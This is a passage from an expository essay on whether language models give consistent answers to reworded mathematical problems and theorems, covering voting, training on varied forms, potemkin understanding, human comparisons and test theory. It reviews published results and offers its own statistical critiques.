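Another way to use the same compute is to have the prover reason before writing each proof. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one attempt with reasoning uses slightly more tokens than eight without it. An ensemble of 64 attempts without reasoning proved 81.5% of the problems in the validation half, compared with 78.1% for eight attempts with reasoning. On the test half, the eight attempts with reasoning did better, proving 71.0% compared with 67.6%. Combining the two methods by spreading 32 reasoning attempts over several statements of each problem raised the test-half score of another prover, Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B, from 71.3% to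 74.4%, but slightly lowered DeepSeek-Prover-V2's.

### Voting over paraphrases and languages

When a problem asks for a number, no checker like Lean can pick out the right answer. The usual substitute is a majority vote, in which the model answers several forms of the problem and the most common answer is chosen. Voting corrects scattered errors but not ones repeated in every wording, as the imaginary models A and B illustrated.

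*Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Lai, Zhang and Nissim, 2025) tested three kinds of vote on 12 open models. The first used eight orderings of the worked examples in the prompt, and the second used the same problem in 11 languages. The third used paraphrases that the model wrote itself. The model solved the original problem, the rewrite alone, both together, and a second rewrite in two different ways, which gave five answers.

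The paraphrase vote raised every model's accuracy compared with a single answer to the original problem. The average gain was about 3 points on GSM8K and 6 points on 500 problems from MATH. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 63.6% to 72.4% on the MATH problems.

Models usually scored lower on the rewrites alone than on the originals, and Lai and colleagues found that some rewrites had lost information. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-72B, which fell from 63.2% to 23.8% on the MATH problems when given only its own rewrites. Its vote still reached 67.0%, but rewriting and solving in one reply gave 74.0%, so poor rewrites can lower a vote's accuracy.

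On 250 human-translated GSM8K problems, the language vote was more accurate than English alone for nine of the 12 models, by up to 4.8 points, and tied for one. Accuracy fell for the other two, from 80.8% to 78.8% for Llama3.1-8B and from 85.6% to 84.0% for Ministral-8B. Both were much weaker in several of the other languages, and every language had an equal vote.

All these gains were measured by comparing a method that uses several answers with a baseline that uses one. A fairer baseline would be a vote over the same number of randomly sampled answers to the original wording. *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024), which introduced voting over paraphrases, does keep the total number of answers fixed, dividing them among the wordings. The choice of baseline matters. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested methods in which a model reviews its own work, and none beat repeated sampling with the same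 amount of compute in any of four settings.

Nor does voting always raise accuracy: it left GPT-4o's score on MATH problems unchanged in the tests by Faghih and colleagues.

Reasoning may make agreement between a model's answers weaker evidence that they are right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected almost 75,000 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. The votes came from repeating the same question, so varying the wording might still make some of the matching wrong answers differ.

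### Training on varied forms

Training can make a model more consistent without extra computation for each question. In *EvolProver*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an existing 7B prover on three kinds of altered Lean statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 made theorems harder or easier, or moved them to another area of mathematics. A program then produced equivalent statements using seven fixed rules, such as reordering the assumptions or replacing a > b with b < a.

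They also trained comparison models without the restatements and without any altered data. The table shows the percentage of Ineq-Comp problems that each model proved in 32 attempts, and the ratio between the two scores:

| Training data | Original inequalities | Transformed inequalities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 43.3 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| With new theorems | 50.4 | 33.1 | 65.6 |
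| With new theorems and restatements | 52.2 | 34.0 | 65.2 |

The success rate on the transformed inequalities more than doubled, but almost all the gain came from the new theorems. The restatements added about one percentage point, or one to two problems out of 150. If the main problem had been too little training on alternative wordings, the restatements should have helped more.

However, the restatements came last and might have added more if used alone. Tian and colleagues say they could not test this because the program works on the output of the other two methods. But its rules apply to any Lean statement, so they could have run it on the public data.

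The source of the proofs may matter too. Tian and colleagues used two stronger provers, one with 671 billion parameters, to generate 50 candidate proofs for each of about 97,000 statements. This left 39,200 statements with proofs for training. The new model therefore learned from better provers as well as from new theorems, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

Ordinary training can also improve consistency. *Beyond Compression* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three paraphrases of each of 100 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each paraphrase. The basic version of Qwen3-4B solved all three paraphrases for 26% of the problems and only one or two for 27%. The finished version, trained further on the outputs of larger models, solved all three for 84% and only one or two for 5%. For Qwen3-8B, the share of problems with all three paraphrases solved rose from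 33% to 87%.

The training was not designed to teach equivalence. Mixed results, where a model solves some paraphrases but not others, are most common at middling accuracy, and the Qwen3 models had moved above that range. DeepSeek-Math-7B was much weaker and moved towards that range, so its share of mixed results rose from 17% to 25% after training, even though it solved all three paraphrases more often.

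### How training can make a model consistently wrong

In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) trained two models to solve GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs. They tested the models on 1,121 problems and about six variants of each. The variants change the numbers, so the answer changes but the same program should work. They also test whether a model recognizes one problem in different forms, though they are not restatements.

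| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Mistral-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 83.6% | 88.2% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy on variants | 69.2% | 74.6% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| Gap in points | 14.4 | 13.7 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Original right, at least one variant wrong | 431 | 212 | 416 | 272 |
| Every version wrong | 20 | 48 | 158 | 204 |
| Every version right (approx.) | 505 | 775 | 240 | 410 |

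The last row is calculated from the published figures, and the rest are as published. Training cut the number of problems with a failed variant by half for Llama and by a third for Mistral, but the accuracy gap hardly narrowed. The number of problems Llama got wrong in every version more than doubled. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models "learn to fail the same way".

A model that uses a different method each time will get some variants of a problem right by chance. Training on worked programs makes it settle on one method for each type of problem. If that method leaves out a step, the model fails whatever the numbers are. Zhou and colleagues inspected 20 of these consistent failures and found that in some the model repeated a single error across all variants, while in others it alternated between a few errors.

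Their conclusion is too pessimistic, however, because most of the added consistency came from correct answers. After training, Llama had about 300 fewer problems with mixed results. About 270 of these became right in every version, and only 28 became wrong in every version. For Mistral, about four fifths of the change was for the better.

The gap looks harder to close partly because it is based on answers scored exactly as given, whereas the problem counts allow for rounding. If the accuracy on variants also allowed for rounding, Llama's gap would fall from 7.6 points to 5.2. About 8% of the variants also have a wrong reference answer, which better training can't fix, although Zhou and colleagues report that removing these variants made only a modest difference.

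The improvement was mostly limited to answers written as programs. When the trained models explained their reasoning in words, they were hardly more consistent than before, and their accuracy on MATH fell slightly. A second version of the training replaced the numbers and names with variables, which should have encouraged a more general method, but the results were almost identical.

The danger is greater when training rewards agreement itself. *Align to the Pivot* (2026) trains a model on mathematics in several languages, giving it a full reward when its answer in another language matches its own English answer and a tenth of that when it doesn't. The reward doesn't depend on whether either answer is correct, so if the English answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat the error in every language.

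Rewarding the majority answer has a similar effect. Suppose a model answers 12 50% of the time and 15, the correct answer, 40% of the time. The vote picks 12, so training makes 12 more common and increases its lead in the next vote. If this continues, agreement rises from 50% to 100% while accuracy falls from 40% to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common on harder problems.

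*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on competition problems with majority votes as the reward, agreement rose much faster than with correct answers as the reward, but accuracy did not keep up. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), rewards of this kind eventually failed for every model tested except one that specialized in mathematics.

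Majority votes can still work as a reward when most of them are right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that even wrong votes may do limited harm if their errors cancel out across many problems instead of pushing the model in a common direction. It also acknowledges that researchers have not settled when training without correct answers works.

A rise in the same-answer rate therefore cannot show whether training helped, since the rate rises whether the model settles on 12 or on 15. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy together with the gap between originals and variants. Accuracy is needed because a model can close the gap by getting worse on the originals. A ratio can fall even when both scores improve, as EvolProver's did slightly when the restatements were added. The number of problems the model gets wrong in every form is also worth reporting, because neither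 voting nor another change of wording is likely to reveal those errors.

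## What inconsistency shows about mathematical understanding

Some researchers take a flip as a sign that the model never understood the theorem. Thomas and Thomas describe the gap between accuracy and consistency as what "separates surface-pattern recognition from genuine mathematical understanding". The reasoning behind such claims has three steps:

1. Anyone who understands a theorem recognizes it in other words.
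2. The model gets one wording right and another wrong, so it does not recognize the theorem in other words.
3. Its correct answer therefore did not come from understanding.

Ohmer and colleagues use the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference to support the idea that understanding carries over between wordings. The reference of an expression is the thing it stands for, and its sense is the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses, but both refer to Venus. Someone who knows that both names refer to Venus will answer a question about it the same way whichever name is used.

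Frege's example also shows a weakness in the argument. Astronomers had to discover that the two names refer to one planet, and people who didn't know this could still understand both names. Similarly, a model may understand two wordings but fail to connect them because it doesn't know some fact. Ohmer and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model write the second wording itself, since a model that can reword a question should treat both versions as the same.

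In *FormInv*, GPT-4o wrote the restatements of the true theorems and was also one of the nine models that answered them. It rejected some of its own restatements, including the one about the divisors of zero. Failure to recognize the equivalence is a poor explanation for these inconsistent answers, although GPT-4o also wrote several false restatements, so it did not always check what it wrote.

If a model reliably changes its answer when only the wording of a theorem changes, then the wording affected the answer. The theorem's content may have affected it too.

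### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful case for the stronger conclusion. It first explains why exams work for people. An exam tests only a few of the things a person could get wrong about a concept, but this is enough because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

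"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every relevant statement or example into valid and invalid. Only one interpretation is correct. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person would answer entirely correctly only with the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone correctly but its interpretation is wrong elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements.

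If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, an exam designed for people may not measure a model's understanding at all.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to judge, write and edit examples. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a poem that didn't follow it, and then said, correctly, that its own words did not rhyme.

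The average failure rates were 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The researchers doubled the error rate on the judging task so that guessing would score 1, so a rate of 0.55 means the models judged about 27% of the examples wrongly.

In another of their tests, which is closer to a flip, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it was an example. The two answers disagreed about 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in 1.5%. In a third test, models graded their own answers to new questions they had written, and 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which disagreed with themselves most in the earlier test, had two of the three lowest rates of unexpected grades, so the tests do not seem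 to measure a single property.

The argument holds only if people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this only informally, by showing examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also concede that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until after applying it a few times.

They therefore tried larger keystones, which combined the definition with several correct judgments of examples. A model then counted as understanding the concept if it answered ten more questions correctly. The larger keystones raised the scores only modestly, but a model with 95% accuracy on each question would answer all ten correctly only about 60% of the time.

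Flips on true-or-false questions are weak evidence of potemkin understanding. Answering "true" to one wording of a theorem is not a keystone even for people, because anyone can guess it. The evidence would be much stronger if a model could prove a theorem and explain why each hypothesis matters, but still rejected an easy restatement.

### Slips and limits

A model may recognize a theorem and still answer a restatement of it incorrectly. Linguists distinguish what a speaker knows (competence) from how they use it on a particular occasion (performance). A tired mathematician can misread "≤" as "≥" without forgetting what either symbol means.

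Random slips explain few of the flips in *FormInv*, because most flips recurred when Thomas and Thomas repeated the question. But repeated failures can also come from a limit on performance rather than a lack of understanding. Most people fail every time they try to multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, even though they understand multiplication and can do it with pencil and paper. A similar test for a model is to check whether it still fails when it can write out intermediate steps.

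*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) reports such a test on simple logic questions. Gu and Chen wrote 350 questions and four variants of each, and checked them by hand. One question gives the rule "If it is raining, then the ground is wet", says that it is raining, and asks about the state of the ground. One variant replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Another asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. Most variants are restatements, but some reverse the right answer.

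GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly without reasoning, but got all five versions right for only 86.6%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 98.9% and 60.3%. Its score for all five versions rose to 85.4% with reasoning at the high setting. GPT-5.4's overall score did not change, but the result for each type of question shows that this hides two opposite effects:

| Type of question (50 of each) | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
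|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Several steps of inference | 100% | 100% |
| "All" and "some" | 92% | 20% |
| All types | 86.6% | 86.6% |

The model could evidently handle most of the nested-negation questions but had lacked the means to work them out, so its earlier failures were limits of performance. Asking for step-by-step thinking without changing the reasoning setting had almost no effect, improving GPT-5.4-mini's score by only 1.4 points.

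The collapse on "all" and "some" came from the answer "cannot be determined", which GPT-5.4 gave to 119 of these 250 questions with reasoning and to five without. Gu and Chen count all these answers as wrong and describe the model as overcautious.

The model may also have applied a different convention from the one used in the questions. In modern logic, "all A are B" does not imply "some A are B", because there may be no A. If some questions rely on that inference, "cannot be determined" is a defensible answer, much as "false" is for a statement about the square root of a negative number.

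### Equivalences that are hard to see

Understanding a theorem does not always require recognizing it in other words, because some equivalences are major results in their own right. The axiom of choice, the well-ordering theorem and Zorn's lemma are equivalent given the other usual axioms of set theory, yet they differ in how plausible they seem to mathematicians. A student can understand the axiom of choice without recognizing it in Zorn's lemma.

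Equivalence is also hard to judge for computer programs. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and no general method can decide this for all pairs. *EquiBench* (2025) tested 19 models on whether pairs of programs were equivalent. The best accuracies in the two hardest categories were 63.8% and 76.2%, where guessing would give 50%. These low scores show that the task is hard, but they do not imply that the models misunderstood the individual programs.

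Restatements of theorems range from trivial to very hard, and failing on an easy one is stronger evidence of poor understanding. Not seeing that "√x ≥ 0" and "0 ≤ √x" are the same claim would count heavily against anyone's understanding of inequalities. It counts much less if someone proves a theorem with Mathlib's definitions but not with Tao's, because the new version requires extra proofs. Replacing "prime" with "has exactly two positive divisors" lies in between, since it is easy for someone who knows the definition, but a person who thinks of primes as "2, 3, 5, 7 and so on" may have to stop and check.

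The argument therefore works best on the easiest restatements, but models make relatively few errors on those, as the results for reversed inequalities showed.

### Understanding in degrees

A model that fails to recognize an easy restatement of a theorem may still partly understand the theorem. People often understand a theorem well enough to use it in familiar cases but not in others. A student may know that a prime number larger than 2 is odd and still hesitate over "no even number above 2 is prime". Most teachers would say this student understands the fact incompletely.

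*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) treats reasoning as approximate invariance. A model's probabilities for its possible answers should hardly change when the wording changes but the logic does not. The paper measures the change by total variation distance, which for a true-or-false question is the difference between the probabilities of answering "true" under the two wordings.

Suppose rewording a theorem lowers the probability a model assigns to "true" from 95% to 85%. At temperature 0, the model answers "true" both times, so its answer doesn't flip. A drop from 55% to 45% is the same size, but it flips the answer. Counting flips can therefore exaggerate small changes near 50% and miss changes of the same size elsewhere.

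However, many of the flips in *FormInv* were systematic rather than borderline, so it is rather generous to say that a model understands those theorems only a little less well in one wording than in another.

A graded view also changes what a benchmark should report. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures the breadth and reliability of a model's abilities together, using several equivalent versions of each question. Its restatements seem fairly sound. Five people judged whether the two versions in each of 1,072 pairs "ask the exact same thing", and their verdicts matched the automatic check for 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. These figures do not show how often the people would have agreed with one another.

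### How consistent people are

If a model's failures show a lack of understanding, people who understand a theorem should not fail in the same way. The largest published contrast between people and models is in *InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, who wrote 1,200 problems, each in four equivalent forms, and tested 15 models. The rate of full consistency was over 98% for people, over 48% for the best systems and below 5% for most models.

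The abstract does not report how many people took part, who they were, how much time they had, or whether each person answered all four forms of a problem. If different people answered different forms, or if one person saw all four side by side, the 98% would not be comparable with the models' scores.

If full consistency means getting all four forms of a problem right, part of the difference must also come from accuracy. A model that was fully consistent on fewer than 5% of problems got at least one of the four forms wrong on more than 95% of them, so its accuracy must have been below about 76%. People who were fully consistent on 98% of problems must have been right at least 98% of the time, so the problems were very easy for them. The result shows that people can be highly consistent on easy problems, but not how they would do on theorems they find difficult.

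Some older experiments give a less flattering picture of people. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Psychologists invented other puzzles that have exactly the same structure but a different story, which they call isomorphs. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, describe two of them, in which three monsters hold globes. The parts correspond as follows, with large and small reversed:

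| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| a disk | a globe | a monster |
| a peg | a monster | a size of globe |
| moving a disk to another peg | passing a globe to another monster | changing the size of a monster's globe |

Any solution to one of these puzzles also solves the others once its moves are translated. Yet people took about twice as long on Monster Change as on Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) found that the hardest version was up to 16 times as hard as the easiest, which was the original with disks and pegs. Some later experiments found smaller differences.

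Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difficulty to memory. In Monster Change, people have to imagine a globe at its new size before comparing it with another monster's globe, so each move gives them one more thing to keep in mind. They began with many slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had learned the rules well enough to plan two moves at a time, they finished quickly and at about the same speed in every version, so the story had made their ability to solve the puzzle harder to use without changing the ability itself.

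A school algebra problem in Koedinger and colleagues (2008) asks for the hourly wage of a waiter who worked for six hours, got $66 in tips and made $81.90 in total. The same problem can be written as the equation 6x + 66 = 81.90, and the answer to both versions is $2.65.

Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, found that beginning algebra students did better on simple story problems than on the equivalent equations, contrary to what teachers and researchers expected. They attributed this to the students' difficulty reading algebraic notation. FORRT's record of attempts to repeat the study lists one, from 2011, which was successful.

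These experiments show that people also find some equivalent problems harder than others, but the comparison with flips is limited. Taking longer over a puzzle differs from contradicting oneself, and the students had not yet mastered equations. It would be much more surprising if a mathematician accepted "√x ≥ 0" and rejected "0 ≤ √x" a minute later. In the small test by Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, the human volunteers were less accurate than the model but a good deal more consistent.

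People's mistakes can resemble those of models more closely in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares answers to short problems about cause and effect, in which changing a single word can change the right answer. People and models often failed on the same versions, and the way a problem was framed affected both. Because people's accuracy was fairly low, the researchers tested another 70 participants to see whether inattention or guessing could explain the errors. The similarity weakens the assumption that models always misunderstand in ways that people don't. It could equally mean that people sometimes rely on patterns instead of reasoning.

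Thomas and Thomas did not test people on their 760 questions. Giving the same questions to mathematics students, with the same instructions and little time to think, would show which restatements a person who knows the theorem recognizes at once. Inconsistent answers on those restatements would be far better evidence that a model doesn't understand the theorem than inconsistent answers on restatements that students also get wrong.

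### What test theory offers

Psychologists call two versions of an exam parallel forms if each person would, on average, get the same score on both and chance affects both equally. The correlation between people's scores on the two versions then measures how reliable the exam is. Thomas and Thomas compare the all-forms-correct rate with this kind of reliability.

The comparison is loose, because parallel forms require equal scores on the whole exam, not matching answers to each pair of questions. The imaginary models A and B from the first section both score 80% on each of five forms, so the forms count as parallel for both models, even though B never gets a theorem right in all five. Claude Haiku did much better on the canonical questions than on their restatements, so those two sets are not parallel forms.

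Generalizability theory, another branch of test theory, does separate A from B, because it divides the variation in scores by source. A's answers vary only from theorem to theorem, while B's vary only between wordings of the same theorem. For Claude Haiku, the published figures imply that roughly 60% to 80% of the variation was between wordings of the same theorem. Errors scattered at random would give about 86%. Wording mattered a great deal for this model, but the choice of theorem also made a difference.

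Measurement invariance requires a test to measure the same thing in every group that takes it. An arithmetic question about baseball scores may fail this requirement if pupils from countries without baseball do worse on it than equally able pupils from elsewhere. Test designers call this differential item functioning. Thomas and Thomas first describe flips as an example of it, but later say, rightly, it seems, that parallel forms are the better comparison because they keep the model the same and change the question.

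Measurement invariance fits the argument of Mancoridis and colleagues much better. They ask whether an exam that measures understanding in people measures the same thing in models. Test designers would answer this by comparing people and models of similar overall ability on each item, which requires data from both.

If consistency reflects mathematical understanding, more consistent models should do better on other tasks that require logic, and consistency should be less strongly linked to performance on tasks that don't. Thomas and Thomas tested this in a pilot with their nine models, using 60 questions on formal logic and, as a control, 60 questions about general facts, all from the MMLU benchmark.

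The invariance gap, a measure of consistency, had a rank correlation of 0.625 with models' results on formal logic and 0.622 with their results on factual recall. A larger gap means a less consistent model, so the correlations with accuracy should be negative, and the published signs are presumably reversed. After adjusting for each model's accuracy on *FormInv*, the correlation with formal logic fell to 0.335. The simplest explanation is that stronger models do better on tasks in general.

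Thomas and Thomas call this "a clean falsification" of the idea that their measure specifically predicts logical ability, but the pilot was too small to show that. With only nine models, none of the three correlations is statistically significant, and the true value behind the 0.625 could plausibly be anything from about zero to 0.9. The pilot could easily have missed a real difference between logic and factual recall. They plan a larger study with at least 20 models and 500 theorems.

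Nobody has yet shown that a model's consistency score predicts its performance elsewhere once its accuracy is known. Inconsistency does seem informative about individual problems, since Bao and colleagues found more of it on problems that other models got wrong. It is therefore a useful warning that a particular answer may be unreliable, even if it doesn't measure understanding.

### The evidence in late 2026

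No published test of theorem restatements appears to cover the leading models of late 2026. The nine models in *FormInv* are much older, and Gu and Chen tested theirs in April. Newer models may flip their answers less often on the same theorems, but that is a guess.

Research on other tasks suggests that the problem persists. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (October 2026) applied rules of logical equivalence to formal premises and translated the results back into English. Even advanced models were substantially less accurate on the rewritten versions and gave unstable answers.

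In November, Kelly and colleagues reported on much easier questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families of four. On average, the five best models succeeded consistently in 85.8% of families and fell short in about 19 of the 136. They succeeded at least once in every family, so these failures are not explained by a complete inability to do the task.

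These figures describe reliability in general more than sensitivity to wording. The four questions in a family are related but not equivalent, and 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing something in a picture. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had failed it in four tries, so the questions are harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, and the failure rates are higher than most users would see.

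### One success and reliable success

AI also had some of its greatest successes in mathematics during the same period. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The theorem, an open problem since the 1970s, implies that the permanent of a matrix has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. Both proofs have Lean versions.

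Systems able to do this may still fail on a reworded question because the two tasks have different standards for success. A model needs to find a proof only once, and a proof checker can pick out that success from any number of failures. If a model proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that 500 independent attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the model will almost certainly find a proof.

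Suppose another model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, and 500 people each ask it in their own words. If the errors are independent, the chance that everyone gets the right answer is also 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. The model is therefore almost certain to give at least one person a wrong answer, for the same reason that a model that is nearly always wrong can be almost certain to prove a theorem with enough attempts.

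*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that even a very low success rate can matter. Five models each made one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. An early version of GPT-6 Astra proved one and disproved another with a counterexample, and the other four models resolved none. Astra's 3% success rate would be dismal on an ordinary exam, but here it means that two open questions now have answers. Astra's other 66 attempts would have cost about $20,000 at the full budget, but none produced a false result that anyone might believe, because only verified solutions counted.

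Repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of success, so a proof of a hard theorem is still evidence of considerable ability. A long proof also requires many correct steps, but a checker such as Lean rejects a faulty step and reports where the problem is, and the model can then repair it. Inconsistency makes the search take more time and compute without making the finished proof less certain. It can even be useful, because a prover that fails on one wording of a theorem may succeed on another.

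Someone who asks a chatbot whether a theorem is true usually has no such checker. They see one answer to one wording and don't know whether another wording would have changed it. To be sure of a right answer, they need a model that answers correctly for every wording they might have chosen. When the question can be stated in Lean, they can ask for a Lean proof instead of a verdict and then only need to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.
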